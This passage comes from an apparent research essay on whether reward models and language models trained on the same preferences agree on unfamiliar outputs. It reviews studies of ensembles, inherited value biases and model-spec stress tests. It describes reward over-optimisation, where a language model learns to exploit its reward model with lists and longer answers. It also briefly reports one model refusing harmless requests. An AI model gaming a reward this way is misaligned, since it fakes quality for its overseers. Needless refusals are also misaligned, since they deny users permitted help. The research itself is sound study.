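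These averages combine six runs that learned to follow the description with three that kept agreeing with the user. If those three stayed near 50% accuracy, the other six must have averaged about 86%. At least in those six, the model could check sums much better than its original answers suggested, so its earlier false agreement was not just due to a lack of knowledge.

In a second experiment, Harris and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model on politically slanted articles. When they labelled each article with its slant and then asked the model for unbiased writing, 64.8% of the results were even-handed, compared with 49.8% for a model trained without labels. The original model had scored 82.0%, so the labels made up for only part of the drop. A related AI system wrote the training articles and another from the same family graded the results, which may have affected the scores.

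This method requires developers to describe the evaluator's weaknesses during training. They can do that when they designed the evaluator, but the SmartVault's raters can't describe tampering they don't know how to detect. Developers would have to hope that a model trained on descriptions of known weaknesses could work out what a rater with no weaknesses would say. Harris and colleagues tested only one model size in each experiment, so it isn't clear whether a more capable model would be better at this.

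## Do reward models trained on the same preferences agree on unfamiliar outputs?

A *reward model* is a learned hypothesis about what people value. Developers train it on human preferences to score outputs, usually by adapting a base model, which has had only general training. They use its scores to pick the best of several drafts or to train a chatbot. They can also train several reward models on the same preferences and check whether they agree about outputs unlike those in the data. This is the closest existing test of whether hypotheses that fit the same data disagree, although the outputs are mostly summaries and chat replies, which are far less novel than a warehouse of puppets.

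### From comparisons to scores

Raters usually see two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. Each training example therefore contains a prompt *x*, a preferred answer and a rejected answer. The *Bradley–Terry model* links these choices to scores. If *r*(*x*, *y*) is the score of answer *y*, the probability that a rater prefers *y*₂ to *y*₁ is

P(*y*₂ beats *y*₁ | *x*) = σ(*r*(*x*, *y*₂) − *r*(*x*, *y*₁)), where σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + *e*^(−*z*)).

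Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, and scores of 3 and 1 give σ(2), or about 0.88. Training adjusts the network to make the raters' choices as probable as possible.

The probability depends only on the difference between the two scores. Scores of 13 and 11 also give 0.88, and adding any amount *C*(*x*) to the score of every answer to a prompt changes none of the probabilities. Two models could therefore agree about every comparison and still give the same answer very different raw scores. To prevent this, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, added a small penalty on the square of the two scores' sum. The penalty pushes scores of 3 and 1, or 13 and 11, towards 1 and −1. Without such a step, the lowest score from a group of models might only show which model had the lowest *C*(*x*).

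An experiment with ten reward models shows how much these offsets can matter. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, trained a 2-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma on about 50,000 comparisons. They then froze the network, added nine more *heads* and trained all ten on the same data. Each head is a list of 2,048 weights that turns the network's last internal representation into a score. The ten models therefore shared all their concepts and could differ only in how they weighted them.

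Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2024), in *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty*, give the variance across these heads on a scale from 1 to 20:

| Test prompts | Mean variance of the preferred answer's score | Mean variance of the difference between the two answers' scores |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 4.22 | 2.37 |
| Harder chat | 4.95 | 0.80 |
| Safety | 5.56 | 1.56 |
| Reasoning | 4.71 | 0.09 |

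If the heads' scores for the two answers varied independently, the variance of the difference would be about twice that of either score. It was much smaller, so most of the apparent disagreement came from offsets, where a head raises or lowers both scores by the same amount. On reasoning prompts, offsets accounted for almost all of the disagreement.

Banerjee and colleagues treat the remaining variance as real disagreement about preferences. Some of it may be, but variance also arises when two heads prefer the same answer by different margins, such as 1 and 4. The nine added heads were also trained for only half a pass through the data, so unfinished training may explain part of the variance. The experiment used only one size of network, so it can't show whether the variance changes with capability.

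Even so, it is a useful limiting case for the optimistic view. Models that share all their concepts can still weigh them differently after training on the same preferences, and how much they differ depends heavily on the subject.

### Five pretrainings and five fine-tunings

Eisenstein and colleagues ran a larger test using Google's T5 language model at three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters). At each size, they pretrained five networks from scratch that differed only in their random seed, which set the starting weights and the sample of text each network saw. They then fine-tuned each network five times with different seeds, which produced 25 reward models for each task at each size.

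Two of the tasks used human comparisons, one of summaries of Reddit posts and the other of replies from a helpful assistant. The third task was to judge whether a news summary was faithful to its article, and its training data labeled examples individually instead of comparing them. On held-out examples similar to the training data, the 25 models were about equally accurate, with standard deviations between 0.3 and 1.2 percentage points.

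To test the reward models on less familiar outputs, Eisenstein and colleagues had a separate language model write several answers to each prompt. They then selected the answer each reward model scored highest, a method called *best-of-n*. The last two columns below show how often two reward models gave the same answer the highest score out of 16.

| Task and model size | Accuracy on held-out comparisons | Same pick, same pretraining | Same pick, different pretraining |
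|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, 220M | 65.8% | 69.5% | 44.7% |
| Summaries, 770M | 69.3% | 65.1% | 39.4% |
| Summaries, 3B | 71.4% | 56.7% | 40.0% |
| Replies, 220M | 66.7% | 62.0% | 40.6% |
| Replies, 770M | 68.5% | 57.9% | 41.3% |
| Replies, 3B | 69.2% | 54.7% | 43.6% |

The reward models agreed far more often than the 6.25% expected from random picks. But at every size, models from different pretrainings made different choices more than half the time. Their concepts were probably very similar, because the five pretrainings used the same design and the same collection of text. The comparisons people supplied did not determine which answer was best.

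As model size increased, agreement between models with different pretraining changed little, falling slightly for summaries and rising slightly for replies. Agreement between models with the same pretraining fell by about 13 points for summaries and 7 for replies. This drop is the opposite of what the optimistic view predicts, but all of these models are tiny by current standards, and three sizes are too few to establish a general law.

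Two models can pick different answers without disagreeing much, because several of the 16 answers may be about equally good. The scores show roughly how much they disagree. Among the 3-billion-parameter models, a random summary scored 0.67 on average, and the summary a model ranked highest scored 2.45. Models with other pretrainings gave that same summary 2.02, so its gain over a random summary was about 76% as large under their scores. That share was 81% for the smallest models and 75% for the middle size. For replies, it rose slightly with model size, from 79% to 81%. By this measure too, models disagreed at every size, with no clear trend.

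### What happens when a system optimises the score

Choosing from 16 drafts is a mild form of search. *Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) goes further by changing the language model itself so that it writes answers with higher scores. Eisenstein and colleagues used the usual objective,

average *r*(*x*, *y*) − λ · KL(new model ‖ starting model).

The second term, the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, grows as the new model's answers become less typical of the starting model. A low λ therefore lets the new model differ more from the starting model.

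Every 2,000 training steps, Eisenstein and colleagues sampled five summaries for each test prompt and compared how pairs of reward models ranked them. The correlation between the rankings fell during training, especially when λ was low, and was substantially lower for pairs from different pretraining runs. The language model had learned to write summaries that suited the particular reward model training it. This supports the argument that search favours disputed plans, at least when a system optimises a single reward model.

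Averaging several reward models reduced the problem. In one test, each method picked the best of 64 summaries, and a larger reward model compared that pick with an ordinary summary. Picks by a single 3-billion-parameter reward model won 85.3% of these comparisons. Averaging five models that shared one pretraining raised this to 87.3%, and averaging five with different pretrainings raised it to 90.0%. Some versions also subtracted points when the five models disagreed, but this made little difference compared with averaging alone.

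Some bad habits survived even when the five models had different pretrainings. Eisenstein and colleagues found several by comparing the trained language models' answers with the original data:

- About 8% of both the preferred and the rejected assistant replies were lists. After training with the averaged scores, the share of lists rose to roughly 50%. Three of the five reward models had the same effect when used alone.
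- Raters preferred slightly longer Reddit summaries. Training doubled the summaries' length and also increased how much they copied from the post.
- Rewarding factual accuracy made news summaries shorter and less specific, with fewer numbers.

In the second case, the shared error came from a real pattern in the training data. "Slightly longer is better" was a reasonable rule there, but summaries twice as long were too rare to test it. Every reward model extended the rule in the same direction, so an ambiguity detector would have had little to flag.

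This also limits the method Banerjee and colleagues propose for using disagreement, which changes the language model less during training where reward models vary more. In a simulated choice among three options, the method cut the chance of ending up worse than at the start from 39% to 0.15%. But the researchers assume that the reward models' scores are centred on the true value, so that errors in different directions cancel out. If every reward model overrates long summaries, the scores may vary little, and the method will then treat a false score as reliable.

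### "Freedom" and "Love"

The T5 models differed only by chance, but in practice developers build reward models from different companies' base models, which may differ more systematically. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) examined ten leading open reward models, six based on Meta's Llama 3 and four on Google's Gemma 2.

Their method developed from a 2025 study that had reward models score every word or word fragment in their vocabularies as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" One developer had trained two reward models on the same preferences. The one based on Gemma gave its highest scores to variations of "Love", and the one based on Llama to variations of "Freedom".

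To see whether this reflected a wider pattern, Christian and colleagues used lists of words that psychologists associate with two concerns: *agency*, which covers individual goals (such as "success" and "ability"), and *communion*, which covers relationships (such as "family" and "friendship"). The ten models ranked these words as answers to 27 questions about the best thing and 27 about the worst.

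Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. Both differences reversed when the question was about the worst thing, as expected if the rankings reflect values and not just a bias toward certain words. The effects were medium-sized, between 0.40 and 0.43 standard deviations.

Llama-based and Gemma-based models both ranked communion words, which concern relationships, among their top ten. These words took an average of 3.67 of the ten places for Llama-based models and 5 for Gemma-based models. Agency words took an average of 2.33 places for Llama-based models and none for Gemma-based models. Saying that Llama values freedom and Gemma values love would therefore exaggerate the result.

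Christian and colleagues found the same contrast in small versions of Llama and Gemma that had not been trained as reward models, both before and after instruction training, so the reward models seem to have inherited it. The two families seem to have the same human concepts but give them different weight. A model could hardly prefer "love" to "freedom" so consistently without representing something of what the words mean.

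*RewardBench 2* (2025) found another inherited difference when it compared reward models on answers from several language models. Each reward model had a slight but statistically significant preference for answers from its own base model or a close relative, even after accounting for the reward models' training data. Developers who use several reward models to check one another may therefore get conflicting results partly because the reward models have different base models.

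### How much did more preference data help?

The ten open reward models came from several developers and differed in size. Three of the four based on Gemma had 27 billion parameters, while none of those based on Llama had more than 8 billion. To reduce these differences, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from a 3-billion-parameter Llama and a 2-billion-parameter Gemma, on the same data with the same settings.

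With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the two models was widest near the start of training and then narrowed. The Gemma model raised its scores for agency words such as "choice" and lowered them for communion words such as "neighbors", while the Llama model raised its score for "families" and lowered it for "accuracy". But the rankings settled about a third of the way through training, and the gap never closed.

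Christian and colleagues then varied the number of preference comparisons from 13,000 to 106,000. More data reduced the final difference, and about 100,000 comparisons seemed necessary to remove most of it. This supports a modest version of the optimistic view, that preference data can correct some of what a model inherits.

Training on the same preferences didn't close the gap for every model. A reward model based on Alibaba's Qwen favoured communion even more than the Gemma model did. Its gap with the other two models remained after 100,000 comparisons, and on the smaller dataset it appeared to widen during training. Two open reward models that another team had trained on more than 630,000 comparisons also differed strikingly. That team's method was designed to preserve the base model's ability to write, and it may have preserved the base model's values too.

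More data probably helps so slowly because most comparisons have little to do with the values in question. A rater who prefers a clearer recipe gives a model almost no evidence about how to choose between freedom and love. If only one comparison in a thousand bears on that choice, 100,000 comparisons contain about 100 useful ones. Christian and colleagues tested only agency and communion in these runs, and note that correcting many inherited differences at once may take even more data.

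### Does the gap grow with model size?

Christian and colleagues also report that the contrast between Llama and Gemma grows in larger models. They calculated this contrast from the probabilities that ordinary instruction-trained models assign to possible answers, and didn't measure it in trained reward models. The same result in reward models would be important evidence that ambiguity grows with capability.

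The calculation relies on a link between rewards and probabilities. If RLHF turned one model into another, we could work out the reward it must have used, up to a constant and an overall scale, from

log *q*(*y*) − log *p*(*y*),

where *p* is the first model's probability of answer *y* and *q* is the second's. We can compute this quantity for any two models, even if nobody trained one from the other. But it gives enormous values to junk that neither model would ever write, such as a fragment with a probability of one in a billion under one model and one in a trillion under the other. Christian and colleagues therefore multiplied it by the average of the two probabilities:

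score = ½(*p* + *q*) · (log *q* − log *p*).

They checked this score by training Gemma to answer with ten words, including "obedience" and "hierarchy". The score correctly picked out the words that had changed.

Next, they compared Llama models from 1 to 70 billion parameters with Gemma models from 2 to 27 billion, using the question about the greatest thing ever. "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" on the Llama side in all 21 pairings. The gap grew with Gemma's size for every Llama model, and with Llama's size for all but one Gemma model.

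Larger models might differ more in what they value, or they might just have sharper distributions, meaning that they put more probability on their most likely answer. Suppose Llama chooses "Freedom" two times in three and "Love" otherwise, while Gemma does the reverse. Their scores for "Freedom" are 0.35 and −0.35, a gap of 0.69. If both models instead choose their most likely answer four times in five, the gap doubles to 1.39, even though neither model's ranking has changed.

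The published scores for one Llama model with 3 billion parameters fit this explanation fairly well:

| Gemma model compared with it | "Freedom" | "Love" | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion parameters | 0.50 | −0.39 | 0.89 |
| 9 billion | 0.83 | −0.62 | 1.45 |
| 27 billion | 1.29 | −0.64 | 1.94 |

The Llama model is the same in each row, so only Gemma's probabilities change. Between the 9- and 27-billion-parameter Gemma models, the score for "Love" hardly changed, and nearly all of the increase came from "Freedom". That score rises as Gemma's probability of answering "Freedom" falls, even when the probability is already tiny. For example, if Llama gives "Freedom" a probability of 30%, lowering Gemma's from 1% to 0.01% raises the score from 0.53 to 1.20, although Gemma would hardly ever give that answer in either case.

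Sharpness may well explain much of the growth with size. Instruction training could contribute too, since companies may train their larger models differently. But sharpness can't explain why the two families have different favourites. It also can't explain the results for the ten reward models, because those used rankings, which don't change when a model becomes more decisive. Comparing the rankings of reward models at several sizes would avoid the sharpness problem, but Christian and colleagues trained theirs at only one size per family.

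The use of one-word answers is another limit. A reward model that scores "Freedom" above "Love" might still agree with one that scores them the other way about a detailed plan that affects both. The 2025 study found similar patterns in answers of two and nine tokens, which is some evidence that the effect extends beyond single words. Nobody knows how often the effect would change which of two realistic plans a reward model scores higher. It is also unclear what agreement should look like on this question, because people disagree about what the greatest thing ever is.

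### Are larger reward models harder to exploit?

The case for larger models is much stronger when the measure is resistance to *over-optimisation*, where training keeps raising a reward model's score while the answers get worse by some other standard. Eisenstein and colleagues trained language models to summarise Reddit posts, using a single reward model of each size, then scored the summaries with a separate, larger reward model.

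| λ (lower allows more change) | 220M reward model | 770M | 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | −0.78 | −0.39 | −0.30 |
| 0.1 | −0.40 | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| 0.03 | −0.46 | 1.51 | 1.59 |
| 0.01 | −1.78 | 1.43 | 1.73 |

With the smallest reward model, the summaries got much worse once λ fell below 0.1. With the middle size, summary quality peaked at 0.03, and with the largest it was still improving at 0.01. Assistant replies followed a similar pattern, except that too much optimization eventually made them worse even with the largest reward model.

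The larger judge was trained on the same preferences, so it may have shared the reward models' mistakes. Eisenstein and colleagues checked the 3-billion-parameter results with PaLM 2, another Google language model that had not been trained on those preferences. Its ratings showed more over-optimisation than the first judge's. The advantage of larger reward models is therefore probably smaller than the table suggests.

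*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) found similar results with larger reward models, ranging from 7 to 72 billion parameters. A language model trained with the smallest tended to raise its scores by writing longer answers, while the answers of one trained with the largest stayed much more stable in length. Training with the largest also produced the best results on a style-corrected chat benchmark. So a bigger reward model can rely less on a shallow feature that fits the same preferences, as the optimistic view predicts.

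Evidence from images and video is more tentative. *SoliReward* (2025) reports that larger video reward models were more accurate, with bigger gains on unfamiliar data than on familiar data. Most of the improvement came between 1 and 8 billion parameters, and going to 14 billion added little. On unfamiliar videos, the largest model's margin between good and bad examples shrank, possibly because it had overfitted the training data. *RewardDance* (2025) found that larger reward models gave more varied scores during training, and interpreted this as a sign that the generator hadn't settled on one way to exploit the reward model. This is weak evidence, because varied scores could have other causes.

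A more accurate reward model isn't always better for training. *CodeScaler* (2026) tested reward models for computer code. Within its own family of models, accuracy on a reward-model benchmark and the quality of the code after training both rose steadily as model size increased from 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. But training with the smallest of them gave an average coding score of 35.4, compared with 29.3 for a competing 8-billion-parameter reward model, even though the smaller model was less accurate on the benchmark (78.8 against 81.5).

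Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, studied this mismatch in creative writing. They trained a 32-billion-parameter reference model on votes for Reddit stories, and it matched 79% of held-out vote results. They then used its choices to train judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, some of which gave a verdict immediately while others reasoned first. The judges compared new stories from a language model in training, and the reference model rated the results.

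At every size, the judges that reasoned before answering matched the reference more often on human-written stories. But in seven of eight comparisons, training with a judge that answered immediately produced a better writer. With a 4-billion-parameter judge that answered immediately, the writer's rating peaked at 961. With the reasoning judge of the same size, it peaked at 803 and then fell to 501, lower than the 542 reached by the same point with an untrained version of the judge.

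Raychev and colleagues trained each type of judge with a different method, so reasoning itself may not be the cause. Their reference is also a learned model, and its judgments of machine-written stories may not match people's. Still, the result shows that a judge can agree closely with the reference on familiar stories but be less useful on the stories its own feedback produces. Among judges that answered immediately, larger ones generally trained better writers, even when the judge was already larger than the writer.

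### Why higher accuracy need not bring higher agreement

Most of these newer results measure how well a reward model matches labels or improves a language model. Few show whether two reward models of the same size would agree.

Accuracy puts a lower limit on agreement. When there are two possible answers, two models disagree only if exactly one of them is wrong. If each is right with frequency *a*, they must agree at least 2*a* − 1 of the time. Two models that are 70% accurate could agree on 40% to 100% of cases, and two that are 90% accurate must agree on at least 80%. Even perfect accuracy would guarantee agreement only on cases like those in the test.

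Below that level, accuracy can rise while agreement falls, as happened with the T5 models. Between the smallest and largest sizes, accuracy on held-out pairs of Reddit summaries rose from 65.8% to 71.4%. Two reward models that were pretrained separately agreed on which of two new summaries was better 81.1% of the time at the smallest size and 78.1% at the largest. For models that shared the same pretraining, agreement fell from 90.4% to 85.9%.

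Those agreement figures are surprisingly high for models that match raters' choices only about 70% of the time. If two models with 71.4% accuracy made mistakes independently, they would agree on about 59% of pairs. The two measurements used different summaries, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the models shared many of their mistakes. Some of these may not be real mistakes, because when a rater makes an unusual choice, sensible models will predict the more common one.

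Agreement can also fall because only some of the larger models correct an error that the smaller ones share. If every small reward model overrates long answers but half of the larger ones learn to ignore length, average accuracy improves and agreement drops.

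## Do shared concepts settle hard value conflicts, for people or for models?

Even if a model had exactly the same concepts as people, including the fine distinctions on which models now agree least, it might not reach a single verdict on a novel plan, because people who share those concepts still disagree with one another. For example, two doctors can use the word "suffering" in the same way for years and then reach opposite conclusions about a new treatment, and a model that copied both perfectly would also copy their disagreement.

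### When a familiar concept meets a new case

So far, the pain clinic in the earlier example has offered only ordinary treatments. Patients' distress fell as their pain became less intense, and raters marked the treatments as good because they relieved suffering. The clinic now proposes a drug that leaves pain just as intense but stops it from bothering patients. People who agree on every fact about the drug could still disagree about whether it relieves suffering.

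Perhaps the concept has never had a rule for such a case. In the 1940s the philosopher Friedrich Waismann argued that most concepts we apply to the world have *open texture*, meaning that however carefully we define them, cases may arise that the definition doesn't settle. He imagined a creature that looked and behaved like a cat but later grew to a gigantic size. We have no rule for deciding whether it is still a cat because we have never needed one.

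Open texture differs from ordinary vagueness, such as uncertainty about how many grains of sand make a heap, because a concept with open texture can still be clear in every case anyone has met. It was clear whether each of the clinic's earlier patients was suffering. But if people have never decided whether suffering depends on intensity or distress, a learner has no decision to discover, however well it understands them.

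The essayist Scott Alexander describes a case in which each person does have a rule, but the rules differ. *Contra Scott Alexander's "The Tails Coming Apart as Metaphor for Life"*, a reply to his essay, quotes his view that happiness is "an amalgam between a bunch of correlated properties", such as positive emotion and a sense of meaning. While these properties rise and fall together, people who weight them differently give the same answers and may never notice the difference. At the extremes, or *tails*, the properties no longer move together, so these people give different answers. In the clinic, one doctor may have learned to judge suffering mainly by intensity and another mainly by distress. They ranked every earlier patient in the same order, and the drug is the first case on which they disagree.

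Suppose that plans' scores on two standards follow bell curves with a correlation of 0.9. The standards will rank two randomly chosen plans in opposite orders about 14% of the time. A plan that scores 3 standard deviations above the mean on one standard will score, on average, 2.7 above the mean on the other, so someone who chooses by the first standard usually loses little by the second.

Pursuing one value in place of another may be a more serious mistake, because the two may be correlated only in familiar cases. A treatment that removed as much distress as possible might leave patients indifferent to a burst appendix. The doctor who cares about intensity would consider that a disaster, not the second-best treatment.

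The reply to Alexander claims that meaning and positive emotion are negatively correlated, because the most meaningful lives involve constant struggle. It even calls the negative correlation perfect, which is hard to believe given how easily people agree that some lives are happier than others. But if the objection is even partly right, people's standards conflict in ordinary lives as well as extreme ones, and we should expect more disagreement than Alexander's account implies.

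Stuart Armstrong, an AI alignment researcher, uses the term *model splintering* for what happens when a learner moves to a new, often more detailed model of the world and a concept that worked in the old one stops working. Suppose the clinic's first AI system represents a single quantity called "pain", and a more capable successor represents intensity and distress separately. The old labels for "pain" don't determine which of the two new variables should replace it.

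Splintering can happen even if the patients and treatments stay the same, because an improvement in the learner causes it. Greater capability can therefore create ambiguity directly.

A learner should respond differently under each account. A few more labels will repair the splintered concept if people can easily tell which new variable they meant, but if people are themselves torn, more labels will only record how they are split.

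### How much disagreement do people leave in place?

If a share *q* of people approve of a plan, two people chosen at random disagree about it with probability 2*q*(1 − *q*), which is 42% when 70% approve. Two value hypotheses that each matched a different person perfectly would disagree just as often, so better concepts can't reduce their disagreement below the rate among people.

The floor on disagreement may be low for most plans. If people split evenly on 2% of plans and agreed on the rest, two such hypotheses would disagree about only 1% of all plans. A system also needs to settle only the conflicts it encounters, which is much easier than finding a moral theory for every possible world. Still, a low average over all plans is not very reassuring if a search tends to pick the plans that divide people.

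A learner could also treat the division as a fact to report. Two hypotheses that both predict 70% approval agree with each other, even though the people they describe are divided. For the clinic, "most people approve, and those who object think that intensity matters" may be the most accurate answer. But that answer doesn't settle whether to supply the drug. Somebody has to choose a way of deciding, such as holding a vote or leaving it to each patient, and people can disagree about that too.

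An ambiguity detector would need a different design to handle such cases, because it treats every answer as correct. If the learner asks the doctor who cares about distress, it will discard every hypothesis that puts intensity first. The remaining hypotheses may then agree about similar drugs, in which case the learner will never discover that other doctors would have objected. To avoid this, it would have to ask several people and record how their answers differ.

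### Twelve models and 300,000 conflicts

In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) ran the largest test of how models handle such conflicts. They started with 3,307 values that Anthropic's Claude models had expressed in real conversations. They drew 150,000 random pairs and, for each pair, had language models write requests that forced a trade-off between the two values. To make the choice harder, they also produced versions in which the user clearly favoured one side.

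Claude Opus 4 and GPT-4.1 responded differently when asked whether an internet company should charge poor rural customers less than wealthy urban ones, a question that sets social equity against business effectiveness. Claude argued strongly for the lower price, while GPT-4.1 stressed profitability. In a summary of the work, Zhang and colleagues say there is no objectively correct answer.

Twelve leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered more than 300,000 of these requests. For each one, Claude 4 Opus wrote a scale from 0, for an answer that strongly opposed a value, to 6, for one that strongly favoured it. An automated judge then matched every answer to a point on the scale. The measure of disagreement was

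D = max(*s*₁, *s*₂),

where *s*₁ and *s*₂ are the standard deviations of the models' scores on the two values. Zhang and colleagues counted a scenario as high-disagreement if D was at least 1.5, which guarantees that at least two models were 3 or more points apart. For example, six scores of 5 and six scores of 2 give exactly 1.5.

At least one pair of models disagreed significantly in more than 220,000 scenarios (about 73%), and most of the models diverged substantially in more than 70,000 (about 23%).

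The first figure can be high even if any two models rarely disagree. Twelve models form 66 pairs, and if each pair had an independent 2% chance of disagreeing, at least one pair would disagree in 74% of scenarios. The pairs aren't independent, because one unusual model affects eleven of them, so a typical pair probably disagreed more than 2% of the time. A single outlier can also push a scenario over the high-disagreement threshold, since eleven scores of 6 and one of 0 give a D of 1.66. Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced the most outliers. Grok 4 often accepted requests that other models treated as harmful, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes refused harmless ones.

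Neither percentage estimates how often models disagree in ordinary use, because the researchers built every scenario to cause conflict. The twelve models also had different training data, so their disagreements aren't strictly between value hypotheses that fit the same data. Some may reflect the companies' different intentions. Claude models expressed ethical responsibility more often than the others, and OpenAI models favoured efficiency.

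### Five models with one set of instructions

Five of the twelve models came from OpenAI, which trains its models to follow a published *model specification* that sets out how they should behave. After removing near-duplicates, the researchers still found 26,295 scenarios with high disagreement among these five, compared with 43,960 among all twelve, so different instructions did not cause all the disagreement.

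Zhang and colleagues then asked whether the five models' answers followed the specification. Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro served as judges, though one of them was also among the five models. Each judge read the specification, the request and the answer. An answer failed if most judges considered it a violation or couldn't tell.

| Result for the five OpenAI models | 1,000 random scenarios | 1,000 scenarios on which the five strongly disagreed |
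|---|---|---|
| All five answers passed | 76.1% | 17.9% |
| Some passed and some failed | 22.8% | 77.0% |
| All five failed | 1.1% | 5.1% |

Cases where all five models violated the specification were 4.6 times as common when the models strongly disagreed. If five quite different answers all break the rules, the rules may contradict each other. For example, a user might ask for information that is risky but has legitimate uses in research. Complying can violate the specification's safety restrictions, while refusing can violate its instruction to assume best intentions.

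But such contradictions probably explain only a small part of the disagreement. In 77% of the high-disagreement scenarios, the judges found some answers acceptable and failed others. The models that failed had apparently misread the rules or given other considerations more weight.

In another 17.9%, the specification permitted all five answers, although they differed widely. One user in a dangerous area asked how to make weapons for self-defence. Every OpenAI model refused to explain how to build a gun from household items, but some suggested other ways to stay safe and others did not. The judges passed all of these answers, so the specification gave no reason to prefer the more helpful ones.

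Models that agree could also be making the same mistake. All five models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good. Zhang and colleagues consider this a violation of the specification, under which models should present views from any point on the spectrum of opinion.

The judges also disagreed with one another. Over 5,000 answers, pairs of judges gave the same verdict between 67.5% and 76.8% of the time. *Fleiss' kappa* corrects such figures for chance:

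κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

The judges agreed about 72% of the time on average. They flagged about 40% of answers overall, and judges flagging at random at that rate would agree 52% of the time (0.4² + 0.6²). Correcting for chance agreement gives κ = (0.72 − 0.52)/(1 − 0.52), or about 0.42, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

Many of the judges' disputes came from different readings of the same words. One user asked a model to rewrite a great-grandmother's account of surviving the Holocaust in modern slang and emojis, and the model declined. Gemini 2.5 Pro approved of the refusal because the specification lets a model push back as a conscientious employee would. Claude 4 Sonnet called it a violation because the specification allows users to have their own material rewritten. Both judges understood the request and the rules,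 and neither reading is absurd. Zhang and colleagues cite work by Buyl and colleagues, which found that human annotators also have considerable discretion even with a detailed specification.

These results depend heavily on automated judges, and Claude models did much of the scoring. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that this could introduce bias, and that the models may also differ for reasons other than gaps in the specification.

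### Do newer models converge on moral questions?

A smaller study, Madur's *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026), found much more agreement on scenarios not chosen only for conflict. It gave 100 moral scenarios to five newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5, and asked for one of two verdicts on each. Madur ran each model with step-by-step reasoning off, or at its lowest setting, and again with light reasoning.

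Without reasoning, all five models gave the same verdict on 79 scenarios and disagreed on the other 21. Those 21 included variants of the footbridge dilemma (whether to push one person to their death to save several others), torture to find a ticking bomb, and editing the genes of human embryos. Madur remarks that trained human raters also tend to disagree on such cases. That fits the idea of a human floor, but he collected no human ratings to test it.

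Five models form ten pairs, and on the disputed scenarios an average of 5.4 pairs agreed. Six pairs agree when one model dissents, and four agree when the models split three to two. The average therefore implies that about 15 of the 21 disputes had a single dissenter and about six were three-to-two splits.

With reasoning, the average number of matching pairs on these scenarios rose to 6.7. Agreement improved on ten scenarios, worsened on four and stayed the same on seven. The improvement isn't statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons in the study. Some of it would probably have appeared without reasoning, because Madur selected these scenarios for their disagreement in the first run, and a second run would likely produce less disagreement by chance. Reasoning also produced a dissenter in four of the 79 scenarios that had been unanimous. Across all the scenarios,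 average agreement rose only from about 9.0 to about 9.1 pairs in ten.

Agreement on familiar dilemmas may also come from memory, since the models were almost certainly trained on textbook discussions of many of them. Models can also reach the same verdict for different reasons. Madur asked each model to name the ethical theory behind its answer. Reasoning changed the theory in 9–19% of scenarios, depending on the model, but changed the verdict in only 1–9%. Models that approve of an action for different reasons may disagree about a plan where those reasons conflict.

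The form of the question can produce disagreement too. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, tested ten models, some of them newer than Madur's, on 20 dilemmas with more than 1.35 million questions. He varied whether the question asked about approving or opposing an action, and which answer came first. Let *p*₊ be the probability that a model endorses the action when it has to say "yes" to do so, and *p*₋ the probability when it has to say "no". The model's stance and its pull towards "yes" are then

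stance = *p*₊ + *p*₋ − 1, pull = *p*₊ − *p*₋.

Suppose one model has *p*₊ = 0.8 and *p*₋ = 0.4, and another has *p*₊ = 0.4 and *p*₋ = 0.8. Both have a stance of 0.2, slightly in favour. But if we only ask whether they approve, the first will usually say "yes" and the second "no", so they will seem to disagree.

These effects were sometimes very large. Without reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a pull of −0.91 on a scale from −1 to 1, so it often said "no" whether the question asked about approving or opposing. The effects were strongest where a model was close to undecided and weaker where it had a firm view. Some of the disputes in a study like Madur's could therefore come from the question format, especially since he used only one. He found that the models' verdicts rarely changed when he reworded a scenario, but rewording a scenario is different from reversing the question.

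When Huang had models rate each option on a scale instead of answering yes or no, the models broadly agreed about which dilemmas favoured breaking a rule for the greater good. Gemini 3 Flash ordered the dilemmas differently, and its ordering stayed stable across many forms of the question, so some of the disagreement was real. The decisions models gave in their own words also matched their ratings well, with a typical correlation of 0.87. Zhang and colleagues scored free-text answers, so the problem with the yes-or-no format is less likely to affect their results.

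None of this measures whether models agree more as they become more capable. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (Kirgis, 2025) comes closer, though it mainly compares models with people. Kirgis asked 21 models to rate 116 short descriptions of bad behaviour from 0 (not at all wrong) to 4 (extremely wrong). In one, an employee jokes with competitors about his company's bad year. He then compared the models' ratings with averages from a survey of Americans.

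Models generally ranked the kinds of wrongdoing much as people did. But they rated violations of care, fairness and liberty more harshly than the average respondent did, and violations of loyalty, authority and sanctity less harshly. At almost every company, the larger and more capable models were further from the human average than the smaller ones. This is some evidence against the optimistic view that better models will track people's values more closely.

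Kirgis calls his results preliminary because he had few questions and responses and only one human sample, and he can't tell which stage of training caused the shift. An average can also misrepresent people who disagree. If half the respondents rate an act 0 and half rate it 4, the average is 2, two points from everyone's rating. A model could move further from the average just by having firmer views, as most people do.

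How much models disagree with each other is also separate from how far their values are from people's. If every company's models came to give less weight to loyalty, they could agree with each other more while moving further from the average person. An ambiguity detector that compared the models would then flag fewer questions about loyalty, just as human guidance became more important.

### Three causes of disagreement

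When two models reach opposite verdicts on the clinic's drug, the cause could lie with people, with the instructions or with the models themselves.

| Cause | How it could divide models over the drug | What could reduce it |
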